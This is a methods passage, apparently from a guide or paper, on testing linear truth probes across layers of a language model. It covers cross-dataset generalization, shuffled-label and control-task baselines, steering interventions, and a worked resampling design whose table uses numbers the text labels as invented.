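| Characters showing it, of 15 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the profile, truth probes work on unfamiliar datasets at all eight layers, though much less well than on familiar ones. At layer 30, probes tested on the same mix of datasets they were trained on were about 96 per cent accurate.

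The profile doesn't show that layer 30 is the best. Layer 18 scores only 0.011 lower, and since the averages cover four datasets, a change of 0.044 on one of them would close the gap. The averages have no error bars. They were also used to choose the layer, so 0.852 is probably a little too high. The paper describes the full profile as "broad rather than sharply peaked", but the score falls by 0.152 between layers 30 and 32. Either neighbouring layers differ a lot on new datasets, or averages over four datasets are very noisy. Resampling the statements and showing each dataset separately would help show which.

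The last two rows of the table are a good model for other studies. The effect of role-play is the drop in the probe's score for false statements the character would not have believed, minus the drop for false statements the character would have believed. The average effect is positive at every layer, so its sign doesn't depend on choosing layer 30. Its size is harder to compare across layers, because a probe's units can differ between them.

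Testing probes on left-out datasets also shows only whether they generalize across the ways those datasets differ. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on plain text. When they put similar statements into the chat format, the probes fell to chance at layers 24 to 30, including the layer that had done best on left-out datasets, but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. To claim more than its datasets cover, a team has to repeat the test with other prompts, other labels and, where they exist, models trained from other random seeds.

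### Rule out shortcuts

A probe may succeed without detecting truth, so the team needs controls. One control is to shuffle the labels before training and rerun everything, including the choice of layer. The nested score should then be about 0.5. *PARALLAX* (2026) shuffles only the test labels, after the probes are trained. This is not enough, because random labels give any fixed set of scores an average AUROC of 0.5, even if the probe saw the test examples in training.

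Chance is often too weak a baseline. In a pilot, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and the probe scored 0.625 by using surface features of the text. Probes at layer 0, before the model has combined any words, scored about 0.62 to 0.67. Wang's real probes scored 0.73 to 0.79. Much of their advantage over chance therefore doesn't require the processing that a model learns in training.

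A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, is another useful baseline. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probes for Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier using only words reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic text and jailbreaks, but only 0.83 for sentiment, where a method using activations reached 0.97. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-based classifier did significantly worse than the probe. When a word-based classifier does nearly as well as the probe, similar probe scores across layers may only mean that vocabulary can be decoded at every layer.

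Control tasks measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label words by part of speech. For the control, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognizing the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

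Subtracting control-task accuracy from probe accuracy reversed the ranking of two layers in ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate at the first layer and 96.6 per cent at the second. On the control task it scored 71.2 and 65.2 per cent, so selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points at the first layer and 31.4 at the second. The probe may have been slightly more accurate at the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

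*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same control label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorization. The objection is fair when selectivity is used to measure linguistic knowledge, but weaker when the aim is to detect memorization.

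Giving each city a random label is not a useful control for truth probes if the data is already split by city, because no probe can learn the test cities' labels and the control will be at chance at every layer. The control then has to target a shortcut that still works on the test cities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only detect position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. A truth study could likewise shuffle labels separately within affirmative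 and negated statements.

### Claim use only after an intervention

None of these steps shows that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, the team has to patch or steer the activations at every candidate layer, because the best layer for steering may lie outside the probe's confidence set. The team should choose the direction and strength on some questions and measure the effect on others. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the answer. The team can then resample the effects to build a confidence set for steering too.

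### One design worked through

Suppose a team wants to know which layer's activations in a 32-layer model are best for telling true statements from false ones. It has five datasets of 500 questions each, with one true and one false statement per question. If the team stores one activation per layer for each of the 5,000 statements, with 4,096 numbers per activation and two bytes per number, the activations take up about 1.3 gigabytes. The team runs the model only once on each statement, because resampling reuses the stored activations.

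In each round, the team resamples the questions within every dataset. At every layer, it trains a probe on each group of four datasets and scores it on the fifth. It then selects the layer with the highest average score over the five left-out datasets. This takes $5 \times 32 = 160$ probe fits. For the nested score, the team also chooses a layer with each dataset set aside in turn, which requires probes trained on three of the other four. There are ten ways to pick three of the five datasets, so this adds $10 \times 32 = 320$ fits.

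$$200 \text{ resamples} \times (160 + 320) \text{ fits} = 96{,}000 \text{ fits}$$

At one second per fit, that takes about 27 hours on one processor core, or 50 minutes on 32 cores. If the team only wants the winning frequencies, 32,000 fits are enough. Nineteen reruns with shuffled labels add 9,120 fits.

The next table uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes, A and B. In both, the paired standard error of the difference between any two layers is assumed to be 0.006.

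| Layer | A: wins of 200 | A: average AUROC | B: wins of 200 | B: average AUROC | B: AUROC on its worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.884 | 22 | 0.907 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.899 | 39 | 0.910 | 0.74 |
| 14 | 196 | 0.912 | 52 | 0.911 | 0.84 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.896 | 41 | 0.910 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.889 | 29 | 0.908 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.880 | 15 | 0.905 | 0.85 |
| All others | 0 | up to 0.875 | 2 | up to 0.892 | not shown |

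Outcome A supports a single layer. Layer 14 wins 98 per cent of the rounds, its lead over layer 13 is more than two standard errors, and the confidence set contains no other layer. The team can say that truth is most readable at layer 14 in this model, with this probe and prompt, on these five datasets. It can't yet extend that claim to datasets in general, because it resampled the questions but not the datasets. Even if two layers were equally good across all possible datasets, one would lead on all five about one time in sixteen.

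In outcome B, layer 14 again wins most often and has nearly the same AUROC, so a paper that reported only the winner would look the same as before. But two randomly chosen resamples would pick the same layer less than one time in five, and the confidence set runs from layer 12 to layer 17. The team could write, "Truth is most readable somewhere in layers 12 to 17 (95 per cent confidence set). Layer 14 won 52 of 200 resamples."

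For a monitor, the last column matters more than the number of wins. Layer 12's average AUROC is only 0.004 below layer 14's, but on one dataset it is 0.61. If that dataset contains the negated statements, layer 12 is a bad choice and layers 14 to 17 are safer.
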